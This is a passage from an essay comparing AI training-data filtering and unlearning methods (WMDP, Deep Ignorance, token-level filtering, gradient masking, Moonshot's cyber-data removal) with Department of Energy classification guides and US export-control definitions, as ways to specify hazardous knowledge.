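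Both figures describe the same result, about three fewer correct answers in every hundred questions. Subtracting chance is sensible because lucky guesses aren't knowledge that a model can lose, but it makes the percentage sensitive to small errors when the starting score is so close to chance. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each accuracy figure. If these margins are standard errors, the 33% reduction has a standard error of about five or six points. The score assumed for a model with no relevant knowledge matters more. If such a model could score 28% by using clues in WMDP's questions, the same 2.9-point fall would be a 51% reduction.

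The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* lowered accuracy on the full set of WMDP biology questions from 52.8% to 39.9%, a 46% reduction by Anthropic's formula. The two filters can't be ranked from these results because the models and questions differ. The results suggest that neither filter removed all the knowledge WMDP measures, at least in its multiple-choice form.

The Anthropic team also read samples of what its classifier had flagged and found that they matched the intended target. This helps detect over-removal, but it can't detect under-removal, because the hazardous documents a filter misses are never flagged.

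### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole manual for apprentice locksmiths, even if only one of its twelve chapters is about lock-picking. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead, which would let a developer remove only that chapter.

The researchers' models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so as a harmless stand-in they tried to remove medicine and keep biology. This is a good test of a boundary because the two subjects share much vocabulary and many facts.

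Nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked, so the researchers made one with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Many features respond to a recognizable subject. One language model described each feature and another classified the descriptions as medical or not, which left about 600 medical features. The researchers labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that showed any medical activity, so that a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would be labeled as a whole. They trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels with less computation. It uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to an infection or to a computer program.

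Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but training does not reward it for predicting them. In the second, a blank marker replaces them, which removed more medical knowledge. They measured the effect by how little training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7000 of the full amount with token filtering and about 1/30 with document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their performance fell slightly in biology but not in more distant subjects. When Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did for any given loss of medical knowledge.

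A filter's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of its labels. When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further errors mattered progressively less. They compensate by lowering the threshold and removing far more text. An aggressive filter discards nearly all the medical tokens and many harmless ones, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Lowering the threshold improves recall but reduces precision, and the more aggressive filters made models worse at everything.

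Incomplete labels did less harm. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. Words that appear equally often in medical and non-medical documents presumably receive mixed labels, which lets the classifier learn to ignore them. In another test, large classifiers were trained on the output of small, inaccurate ones. The large token classifier outperformed the small one it learned from, but the large document classifier did worse than its small counterpart. So an expert who can say only "this paper is hazardous" may still supply enough information to train a filter that works on individual tokens.

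These results concern mistakes in applying a boundary someone has already chosen. If the specification wrongly treats vaccine production as hazardous, every label on that subject will be wrong in the same direction, and a classifier that generalizes well will remove more of the text about it. Rathi and Radford could measure improvement because they had decided in advance what counted as medicine. They acknowledge that their classifier finds text related to a subject, not necessarily text that gives a model an ability, and that dual-use information is hard to filter correctly.

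The filtered models also lost some ability to make distinctions within the removed subject. A simple classifier using a filtered model's internal activity could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's, but it was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. If a developer removes a broad subject and later wants the model to refuse questions about only one part of it, the model may therefore be unable to tell which part a question belongs to.

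### Confining the knowledge to part of the network

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, leave the hazardous text in the training data and try to control where the model stores what it learns. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. (A gradient is the signal that tells training how to adjust each weight.) Training then treats a document according to its label:

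| Label | While the model reads the document | Weights that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | The whole network is active | Only the reserved part |
| Retain | The reserved part is switched off | Only the rest |
| None | The whole network is active | Both |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network was trained to work without them, so it should perform much as before.

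The third row is the important one for a specification because it lets a labeler leave doubtful documents unlabeled. An ordinary filter must keep or drop each document, and the model learns from any hazardous text the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, the labeled examples train the reserved part of the network to handle the subject, and unlabeled documents on the same subject then tend to change that part too. The researchers confirmed this by measuring which weights such documents would adjust.

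One test of the method's tolerance for missing labels used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabeled. After the reserved weights were zeroed, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the second number divided by the first, was about 0.7%. For an ordinary filter that missed the same text, leakage would be 100% by definition. In the largest model in this experiment, leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, but it was higher in smaller models.

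Spanish and English are unusually easy to tell apart, though, and few documents are halfway between them. In a second experiment, where the boundary was less clear, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using an automatic classifier that gave each article a single topic. An article on a disease might be classified as medicine and still contain plenty of biology. At any given level of general ability, their method removed more biology than ordinary filtering did. Restoring the lost biology took seven times as much further training as it did after RMU, and about as much as it did after the stricter of two ordinary filters. The method used roughly 5% more computation.

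The largest of these models had 254 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers measured how well it predicted biology text but did not test it for dangerous abilities. They also note that biology made up about 4% of their training data, probably a larger share than truly hazardous material would. It is an open question whether the method works as well on rarer subjects, since training needs enough labeled examples to concentrate knowledge of the subject in the reserved part of the model.

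Leaving borderline papers unlabeled spares the developer thousands of hard decisions. Where a paper's contents go during training then depends on how closely it resembles the labeled examples, so the developer can no longer say whether a particular paper was treated as hazardous.

### Drawing the line by category

Some developers exclude an entire category of data instead of judging individual documents. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 model was trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion made Evo 2 weak on those viruses, but outside researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training it further on viral sequences.

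A rule like this is easy to apply and check because genome databases already record what kind of organism a sequence comes from. Two people working separately would remove almost the same entries, and none of the text filters is nearly that consistent. But the category is only loosely connected to the harm. It includes many viruses that don't threaten people, some of which infect only plants, and it excludes bacteria, although some of them cause deadly diseases.

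Ordinary text has no such ready-made labels, and its categories overlap. In the Wikipedia experiment, one of the ordinary filters that Shilov and colleagues used for comparison removed only articles labeled as biology. The stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because articles on those subjects often contain some biology. The model trained with the stricter filter knew less biology but also did worse on the other three subjects, and the narrower filter better balanced removing biology against preserving those subjects. With categories this broad, a developer can adjust the boundary only by adding or dropping a whole subject.

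### What developers disclose

Most leading AI companies do at least basic safety filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. Outsiders know little about what these companies choose to remove. *Deep Ignorance* observed in 2025 that several companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was, or how they judged the result.

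Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, disclosed somewhat more in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot described as its most capable open-weight model of its size class. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training text and its reinforcement-learning practice environments, while trying to preserve general programming skill. The model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

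The filtered model still did better on that test than Moonshot's previous model. Removing the data slowed the capability's growth but didn't reverse it, perhaps because a model that programs well needs little specialized text to find a flaw in a program. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would raise the highest level of cyber capability available. The filter may meet that aim if other available models are already stronger.

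"Cybersecurity-related data" is far broader than anything in WMDP's scheme, which was at least meant to separate offensive techniques from the basics of computer security. It could include guides to writing secure code, public warnings about known flaws, or advice on configuring a firewall. If Moonshot removed all of these, defenders lost more than the 9.5-point drop indicates, because the test measures only the ability to attack. If it kept some of them, it must have used a narrower rule, which neither news report describes.

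## How does a secrecy classification guide say what is secret, and where has it failed?

Governments have been writing down which knowledge to withhold for much longer than AI companies have. US agencies use classification guides, which list topics and give the classification level, if any, of the information on each. The Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons secrets, and its guides are the most useful comparison because they deal largely with science and engineering and much of the knowledge near their boundaries has peaceful uses.

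### Two defaults

The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) describes two parallel secrecy systems. One covers national security information, which includes military plans, intelligence and foreign relations. Information in this system becomes secret only when an authorized official decides that it should. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do, and must try to set a date or event at which the secrecy will end.

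The other system, for nuclear information, comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress first passed in 1946. Its central category, Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the uranium and plutonium that go into them, and on the use of those materials to generate energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), anything that fits this definition is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone having to decide so. It stays secret until officials expressly release it, as they have with almost everything about energy production. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and is still secret despite its name.

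The nuclear rule therefore withholds information that nobody has considered, while the other rule leaves it open. A born-secret rule covers discoveries its drafters could not foresee, but it leaves scientists unsure what they may publish. Quist (1993), a classification officer at the government's Oak Ridge nuclear site, set out the principles behind both systems in *Security Classification of Information*. In the early years, Quist recounts, officials released so little that researchers could not tell which findings in their own fields were unrestricted. One proposal was that the government publish detailed catalogs of data outside the restricted category. Scientists needed to know what they could share as well as what they had to withhold, much as an unlearning method needs a retain set as well as a forget set.

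### One decision, many documents

Original classification is the decision that a kind of information is secret. Most of the daily work is derivative classification, which applies that decision to a particular document. In a review of its guides, the Department of Energy (2022) counted ten officials who had authority to make original decisions, though one of the ten, the director of its Office of Classification, made almost all of them. At headquarters, 534 derivative classifiers applied those decisions.

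A derivative classifier reads a document, finds the guide topic that matches its contents, and copies the level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on the expected damage) and the declassification instruction from the guide. Candidates for the job take a test on each guide they will use. They classify sample sentences and paragraphs and cite the topic behind each answer, and they must pass again every four years. The Department graded 2,679 of these tests in five years, but its report gives no pass rates, so readers can't tell from it how often trained people still get the answer wrong.

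Federal rules require a guide to state precisely, for each element of information, what requires protection, the classification level, the reason, and a date or event for declassification. The guide must also include its date of issue or last review, the name or identifier of the official who approved it, and a contact for questions. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5200.1-H* (1999), a handbook for guide writers, has them check existing guidance and the state of the art in the field before they decide what to classify.

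### What an entry looks like

Outsiders can read most of the safeguards and security chapter in the Department of Energy's *Historical Records Declassification Guide* (2005), or CG-HR-3, because the Department released a copy in 2006 with the more sensitive topics deleted. Reviewers used this guide to decide which national security information should stay secret for more than 25 years, the age at which most of it loses its classification automatically. In simplified form, two pairs of entries look like this:

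| Topic | Ruling | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|
| **2.5 Automated information systems** | | |
| 2.5.1 Obsolete systems no longer in use | Declassified | |
| 2.5.2 Security measures | Retain classification [25X2; EV] | When the system is obsolete or no longer in use |
| **2.11.2 Questions for getting a malefactor to reveal information** | | |
| 2.11.2.1 The bare questions | Declassified | |
| 2.11.2.2 The same questions with elaboration | Retain classification [25X2; EV] | When the information no longer benefits a malefactor |

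In the code, 25X marks an exemption from automatic declassification at 25 years. The 2 means the exemption applies because the information would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. EV means the information stays secret until an event described in a note under the entry.

Each pair puts a secret item beside a similar one that reviewers can release, which shows them roughly where the boundary is. The second pair leaves more to their judgment because the entry does not define how much explanation counts as elaboration. Other entries in the chapter split a topic by date. For example, descriptions of the threats that a site must withstand are open if the document dates from before 1980 and secret if it is later.

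Many guides also separate a general fact from a specific value. The public needs some figure for the hazardous materials in weapons to estimate environmental effects, so the 1997 review group suggested publishing a "not to exceed" value if the exact quantity had to stay secret. The group also thought that officials could consider releasing the reliability a weapon is required to have, while keeping secret its actual reliability as shown by tests and assessments.

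Under CG-HR-3, a historical record on safeguards and security that none of the guide's topics covers is unclassified, but a reviewer with any doubt about it should refer it to the Department's classification office. A more senior person therefore settles the doubtful cases, whereas selective gradient masking leaves them to the training process.

### Plans and facts of nature

Writing a good guide entry is pointless if secrecy can't protect the information. Quist's chapter on *Subjective and Objective Secrets* discusses a distinction L. N. Ridenour drew in 1945. A subjective secret is something people have decided, such as the time and place of an invasion. It can be stated in a few words that anyone can understand, but an outsider cannot work it out. Its owners can change it if it leaks, and it expires once the invasion begins. An objective secret is a fact of nature or a technique that exploits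 one. Explaining it may take long reports that only specialists can follow, and other people can discover it for themselves.

Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that if he thought of a number and kept it to himself, nobody could find it out, but if he refused to reveal a physical quantity needed for a bomb, other scientists could measure it without his help. They might need years and a great deal of money, so the secret could last a long time, but its owner cannot make it permanent or replace it with a new fact after a leak. Weapons technology is also hard to contain because hundreds or thousands of designers, manufacturers and users need it, whereas a few staff officers can keep an invasion plan secret.

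The 1997 group considered techniques somewhat easier to protect than the underlying science, because an adversary may have several ways to exploit the same fact but has to find one that works. For the same reason, estimates of how long a technique will stay secret can be badly wrong. A methodical investigator may spend heavily and miss it, while a clever one may reach the same result by another route at little cost.

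Secrecy therefore only delays the spread of objective information. The 1997 group concluded that classification could delay a country's first nuclear weapon but not prevent it, and could make more advanced weapons significantly slower and more expensive to develop. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study*, completed in 1992, reached a similar view and attributed the slow spread of nuclear weapons mainly to political decisions by countries that could have built them. The small number of nuclear powers is thus weak evidence that the guides worked.

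Nearly all hazardous knowledge in a language model is objective, meaning that others can discover it independently. A capable model may still derive a removed fact or look it up, so the value of removal depends partly on how much harder it makes either one.

Before turning to harm, Quist asks three questions about control: whether the government has the power to control the information, whether adversaries already know it, and whether they can readily obtain it. The WMDP paper acknowledges that a low-skilled person could find much of the material behind some of its biology questions by routine searching. Under Quist's third question, that would count against classifying the material.

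The next step is to weigh the damage from disclosure against its benefits. Quist lists six criteria for the risks, including whether disclosure would help other nations develop weapons, improve them or make materials for them. Eight criteria cover the benefits, including scientific progress, technology transfer, public discussion and education, and savings on the cost of secrecy. The credibility of the classification program appears on both lists. A specification for unlearning that lists only hazards leaves out the benefits that a model's legitimate users lose when knowledge is removed.

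Quist also recommends two steps that the rules of the time left optional, which are defining the information precisely and recording why it is secret. If a guide classifies an aircraft's speed without giving a value, a derivative classifier has to guess what is covered, and "significant advances" in a technology is even vaguer. A guide precise enough to avoid this usually has to be secret itself. Recording the reason helps the classifier with cases that the guide's author did not foresee. Quist argues that information probably should not be classified if nobody can give a definite reason for it. In 1970, the Department of Defense itself listed the lack of a specific rationale among three major causes of over-classification.

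### What auditors found in the archives

From 1999 onward, agencies went back through records that the public could already read at the National Archives, looking for secrets that earlier reviewers had released by mistake. They and the Archives' own staff withdrew at least 25,315 records. Historians complained, and the office that oversees classification across the government examined a sample of 1,353. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) reports that 64% of the withdrawals were appropriate, 24% were clearly inappropriate and 12% were questionable. The results varied greatly between the separate efforts:

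| Who reviewed the records | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA (State Department intelligence files) | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Archives staff (Kennedy Library) | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA (documents found online) | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

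The 24% figure gives too much weight to the smaller efforts. It also includes all 134 of the emergency agency's records, which the auditors judged inappropriate because the agency had no legal power to reclassify them, whatever they contained. Weighting each effort by the number of records it withdrew lowers the clearly inappropriate share to about 12% and raises the questionable share to about 17%.

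The auditors were lenient in counting a withdrawal as appropriate if any information in the record met the standard for secrecy. Among the documents found online, about 45% of the withdrawals they judged appropriate qualified only because a CIA official's name appeared in the list of people who had received a copy. Nearly all of these involved one of the same two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of those names elsewhere.

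The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treats the audit as a snapshot of classification throughout the government. The oversight office's director also thought the problems reflected the whole system. That may be right, but the audit's percentages do not apply to classified records in general, because agencies had picked out these records as suspicious and most were decades old.

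Some of the errors resemble those of a keyword filter. CIA reviewers withdrew records because they contained the word "intelligence", even though the records did not refer to the agency. They also withdrew records they knew were unclassified, to make it harder to tell which ones mattered. When the agency reviewed its initial withdrawals from the State Department files, it proposed to keep less than 1% of them entirely secret and 68% partly secret, and to release 32%. It ended up withholding all of them, plus about the same number of unclassified records.

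Other errors came from the guides. The auditors called a withdrawal questionable if the guide was too vague to settle the case, or if reviewers had handled similar information differently elsewhere in the collection. Each of several revisions to the Air Force's guide released more information, so some withdrawals that were correct at the time had become wrong by the time of the audit. Air Force reviewers also judged the intelligence methods they had set out to protect more accurately than the secrets they came across from twenty or more other agencies.

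The auditors' broadest criticism was that reviewers asked whether they could keep a record secret but seldom asked whether they should. Some of the withdrawn information was already available in published government histories or the CIA's public database. Removing a fifty-year-old document from an open shelf could also draw attention to a secret that nobody had noticed.

### When reviewers disagree

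In 2002 a team of experienced Archives reviewers checked nearly 200,000 pages at the Kennedy Library and picked out 405 documents that staff might have released without authority. By the time of the audit, the agencies responsible for the information had ruled on 399 of them. They found that 319 were unclassified or could be released in full and only 80 contained anything to withhold, a precision of 20%. The team was looking for possible problems, and many false alarms are acceptable in a first screen if someone checks them afterward. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, a similar screen for web pages, had a precision of about 11%.

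The table's 98% for the Kennedy Library is harder to reconcile with the agencies' decisions. They had ruled on 466 of the 816 records withdrawn there and had returned 423 of those to the public in whole or in part. This may be partly because the auditors and the agencies were answering different questions. The auditors asked whether anything in a record still met the standard for secrecy, but an agency can choose to release information that meets it. Labelers for a forget set could disagree in the same way if the specification doesn't make clear whether they should mark everything that could help an attacker or only what is worth removing from the model.

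### Secrets that got through

Reviewers also released information that they should have kept secret. Congress required the Energy Department to search for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data in records that other agencies had declassified. Searchers went through about 52 million pages and found 25 documents that should not have been public, according to the department's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999). About 40 of the documents' roughly 560 pages were classified. The public had had access to the documents for one to four years, though there was no direct evidence that anyone had obtained and used the secrets.

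Later searches found such pages at a much higher rate. The Department of Energy reported 94 among two million pages in its seventh report and 574 among 1.28 million in its twelfth. Its nineteenth report listed 115 among just over 150,000 (Aftergood, 2006). The rate rose from less than one page per million to more than 700. The Department may have moved on to collections more likely to contain nuclear secrets, so the rise does not necessarily mean that reviewers had become more careless. Most of the releases concerned the locations of old weapons depots, but some included design information.

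These figures measure how much secret material remained in the released pages. They don't measure recall, which also depends on how much secret material the original reviewers caught. Similarly, a developer who finds little hazardous text in a filtered data set can't conclude that the filter caught most of it, because the data may have contained little to begin with.

Quist recounts that a review of several million of the Department's documents in the early and middle 1970s had already produced numerous declassification errors of this kind. The Department responded by writing new guides for its weapons programs, in which it tried to explain specifically why information was secret.

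### Guides that age and conflict

When the 1997 group examined the Department's guides, there were more than 50 at headquarters and about 800 at local sites, and some of them conflicted. Nearly all information on processing tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons and in fusion research, was secret at production sites, but much of it could be released under special guides for the fusion program. Two derivative classifiers could therefore follow different guides correctly and reach opposite decisions about the same information.

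Other rules stayed in force after the reasons for them had gone. The government first hid the size of its nuclear stockpile because it had so few weapons. Officials also classified production plans, unit costs and reactor power levels, because someone could have combined them to estimate the total. The stockpile later grew to tens of thousands of weapons, but its size and a large body of related information remained secret. According to the Department of Energy, this restrained public debate about nuclear policy, safety, health and the environment.

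Classifying whole documents made the problem worse. Most agencies marked each portion of a document separately, but the Energy Department generally gave the entire document the level of its most sensitive part. One sensitive paragraph was enough to classify an otherwise harmless report, and later reviewers had to find that paragraph again.

For the 1992 study, researchers conducted more than 200 interviews with officials, scientists, business people and public-interest groups. Many of those interviewed believed that the Department classified far too much, but there was no general agreement on what it should release.

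### Higher fences around less

The 1997 review was an attempt to settle that question topic by topic. Albert Narath chaired the group, whose seven working parties divided the headquarters guides among them. Members of the public had asked for "high fences" around truly sensitive subjects and the release of a large volume of less sensitive material. The group recommended declassification actions on 62 topics and stricter protection for 137 others, most of which concerned weapon design or unauthorized use. It argued that the Department could guard its remaining secrets better if there were fewer of them and fewer people needed them. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter from a US commission on secrecy, makes much the same argument for the government as a whole.

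The group also proposed reversing the nuclear default by changing the Atomic Energy Act's "all data concerning" weapons to all data "designated by the Secretary of Energy" concerning them. The broad wording had made sense when nobody knew where nuclear research would lead, but the group thought that, after four decades of experience and with detailed guides in place, it mainly encouraged over-classification.

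Another proposal would have allowed the Secretary to reclassify information released in error. The group reasoned that officials who cannot take back a mistake are timid about releasing anything. A developer faces the same problem more acutely when it publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can later remove hazardous knowledge it missed.

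The group did not get every change it wanted. It sought to eliminate Formerly Restricted Data as a category, but the U.S. Code still used the term in July 2026 and still required regular reports on accidental releases of such data. The Department of Energy has also continued to treat the Atomic Energy Act as the basis for Restricted Data.

Periodic review of classification guides became routine. A 2009 executive order required agencies with significant classification programs to review their guides by July 2012. The Department of Energy (2012) took more than two years over its first review and recommended clearer and simpler guidance. The National Coalition for History reports that the Navy set up a system to find differences between its many guides.

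By its 2022 review, the Energy Department had 128 guides. Staff checked the 3,374 topics on national security information, which appeared in 88 of the guides. The review covered only information classified under the executive order, so it excluded Restricted Data. Staff recommended a longer period of secrecy for 12 topics and a shorter one for none. They also recommended adding six exemptions from automatic declassification, removing two, and canceling one guide. There may have been so few changes for a review of this size because the guides were already in good order, since the Department also updates them between reviews. But each guide's main author checked its topics, and authors may be slow to find fault with their own rules.

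The Department has made more progress on keeping guides consistent. Each topic now has a rationale, a history of changes, and links to topics elsewhere that cover the same information, so staff can update them together. Topics also have "keystones", which identify the specific information the Department is trying to protect. A reviewer can then ask whether a topic still protects its keystone, which is a more definite question than whether the topic seems sensitive.

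### Labeling a forget set

The company with the locksmiths' assistant could write its rule in the same form. Topic 3.1.1 might cover the fact that pin locks can be picked and the names of the tools, and labelers would put passages about it in the retain set. Topic 3.1.2 might cover working instructions for picking a lock model now in common use. Labelers would put those in the forget set, and the company would list the reason as "lets a novice open someone else's door." It would reconsider the topic when the lock went out of use.

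Entries like these would make labelers' decisions easier to check. The specialists who screened WMDP's questions relied on their own views of risk, so nobody can tell whether two of them would have flagged the same question for the same reason. If labelers had to cite a topic for each passage, and two of them labeled a sample separately, the company could trace a disagreement either to a vague entry or to a mistake in applying a clear one. The company should also have them label passages rather than whole documents where it can, since over nine-tenths of the pages in the 25 documents that the Energy Department found in 1999 were harmless.

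The archives also show why a company should check samples of both the text it removes and the text it keeps. The 2006 auditors examined withdrawn records and found some that should have stayed public, while the Energy Department searched released records and found some that should have been withheld. Anthropic's researchers checked only text that their filter removed. For both kinds of check, the people checking the labels should not be the people who wrote the rule.

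Derivative classifiers who use an Energy Department guide can challenge a topic they think is wrong, and the Department's declassification decisions typically begin with such a challenge. An AI developer has less help of this kind, because the people who use its model rarely see the forget set. They may notice that the model is poor at virology, but they cannot identify the topic responsible.

Better labels will also achieve little if the unlearning method responds mainly to keywords, as RMU seems to. Even if a company divided lock-picking into fifty careful topics, such a method could still suppress anything containing the word "lock". Filters that work on individual tokens can make better use of fine distinctions if their labels are accurate enough.

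## How do export rules separate controlled technical data from open science, and where have they failed?

Officials write classification guides mainly for people who already have access to secrets. Export rules apply to everyone, including companies and university scientists whose work was never classified. They determine what can be shared with foreigners without the government's permission, so a professor has to be able to apply them to her own data. Several people who disagreed with the government's decisions went to court, and their cases left a public record of where the definitions caused problems.

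### Control starts with a thing

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defense articles (the weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, the more sensitive of which are on the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that the EAR also cover unlisted goods, but that an item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export license.

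Both regimes start with a list of items and control information according to what it would let someone do with a listed item. A scientist deciding whether she may send a file abroad therefore asks first which listed item it concerns, and if there is none, the inquiry usually ends there. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives proprietary information on how to produce particular pathogens and toxins as examples of controlled technology. WMDP, by contrast, started with the steps of an attack and ended up with broad subject areas such as virology, which covers far more than the production of one listed virus.

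Export rules depend on who receives information as well as what it contains. Sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, an American who shares such information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office has exported it to Canada.

### The ITAR definition, piece by piece

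The ITAR's term for controlled information is "technical data." The definition in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Technical data*, 22 CFR 120.33) has a main clause, three additional categories and several exclusions.

The main clause covers information "required" for any of ten activities, including designing, making, operating, repairing and modifying a defense article. The section also covers classified information about defense articles and certain related items, information under an invention secrecy order, and software directly related to defense articles. The ten activities are broad enough to include a repair manual as well as a blueprint, so the main limit on the clause is the word "required", which the section does not define.

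The definition of controlled technical data excludes general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", information in the public domain, some telemetry data, basic marketing information about what an article is for, and general descriptions of systems. A company could do the same for its locksmiths' assistant by marking instructions for opening a particular lock as controlled, then excluding how springs work, what the manufacturer's brochure contains, and the fact that the lock has pins.

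The exclusion for common teaching is unusually easy to check because it depends on whether schools and universities commonly teach a principle, not on how dangerous the principle is. It is less clear for advanced courses that only a few departments offer, and its coverage shifts as curricula change. Applying it would still have caught the most obvious error in the WMDP experiments, where RMU reduced accuracy on introductory virology to chance. Developers could apply the exclusion by drawing a retain set from standard textbooks in the subject nearest the hazard, although Li and colleagues found that RMU worked worse when the retain text resembled the forget text.

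### What "required" means under the EAR

In the EAR, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use, maintain or repair an item. Entries on the Control List typically cover only technology "required" for a listed item. BIS defines required technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance level, characteristic or function.

The definition includes an example in which the list controls a product if it operates at 400 MHz or more. Production techniques A, B and C get a manufacturer no further than 399 MHz, but adding D and E gets it to 400 MHz or beyond. The manufacturer needs all five techniques, but only D and E are "required" technology, because they take the product across the threshold. The rule therefore controls D and E and leaves A, B and C uncontrolled.

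This is probably the most useful idea in either set of rules for someone writing a specification, because it separates knowledge specific to the attack from everything else an attacker needs. An attacker needs basic cell biology, but medical students need it too, and the test does not cover it. Targeting only D and E should reduce over-removal.

Applying the test to hazardous knowledge is harder than the example suggests. Few biological hazards have a single measure, like clock speed, that could serve as the threshold. A capable model that keeps A, B and C might also work out D and E on its own. The test also becomes broad when the list entry it relies on is broad. For some military aircraft, the controlled characteristic is simply being "for military use", and BIS explains that the controls then cover any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for that use, however insignificant. An AI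 company that set "useful for bioterrorism" as its threshold would have the same problem.

The EAR apply a related test to parts and components, based on whether they were "specially designed" for a controlled item. The definition excludes screws, washers and wire outright, and it can also exclude a part that does the same job in an ordinary product. In one of BIS's examples, a gasket used in a lightly controlled tractor is not "specially designed" if manufacturers also use it in pickup trucks. Labelers could similarly keep a laboratory technique if ordinary research uses it in the same form. That rule would have kept "taq dna polymerase" off the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, where it appears in the published sample.

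### When publication ends control

Both regimes generally exclude from control information that is already public, but their exclusions differ in ways that matter to anyone who puts work online.

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities | Excludes material released by instruction in a catalog course or its teaching laboratory |
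| Publication | Specified channels, including bookstores, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States; release in any other form needs a government agency's approval | Any release to the public without restrictions on further distribution, including on a public website |
| Fundamental research | Science and engineering at accredited US institutions of higher learning | Science, engineering or mathematics, with no limit to universities |
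| How research loses the exclusion | The university or its researchers accept limits on publication, or government controls on access and dissemination apply | Researchers accept restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons |

The ITAR column comes from CustomsMobile's *Public domain*, a copy of 22 CFR 120.34. The University of Mississippi warns its researchers that "public domain" here has nothing to do with copyright. The State Department proposed new definitions in *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), but the text in 2026 still lists newsstands and second-class mail and has no separate entry for the internet. BIS (2016) did update its own terms.

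Under the EAR's definition of fundamental research (15 CFR 734.8), results are not subject to the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them and are allowed to do so. This holds even if a sponsor checks a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. But if a company decides to keep a result to itself, the result becomes subject to the EAR, even though its content is the same.

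### Why an AI developer cannot copy the publication rule

A developer that exempted published material would have almost nothing to remove. WMDP's biology forget set consists of papers indexed in PubMed, and the *Deep Ignorance* filters worked mainly on public web pages. Nearly all of this material would count as published under the EAR.

One reason for excluding published information is that controlling what is already widely available would be futile. This is nearly true for exports, since a foreign government can simply buy the journal. AI developers worry most about less capable people. A novice may have legal access to every relevant paper and still not know which ones matter or how to follow them, and a model can help with both. A developer therefore can't judge from publication alone how much easier a model makes the information to find and use.

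Free speech is the other reason, and it applies even less well to AI training data. A company that leaves library books out of its training data may make its product worse, but it doesn't restrain anyone's speech, as a government does when it punishes someone for repeating what those books say.

The ITAR also control "defense services", which include training foreigners in the design or use of defense articles. UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases* notes that this control may apply even if the information is in the public domain. An engineer who uses library books to train foreigners in this way may therefore need a license, even though the library doesn't need one to provide the books. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions gives the user something closer to the engineer's help than to the library's books.

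Publication could still count as evidence on Quist's question of whether adversaries can readily obtain the information. Removing a fact from a model will hardly slow anyone down if every introductory textbook explains it, but removing one published only in an obscure conference paper might matter a great deal.

### The same code on paper and on disk

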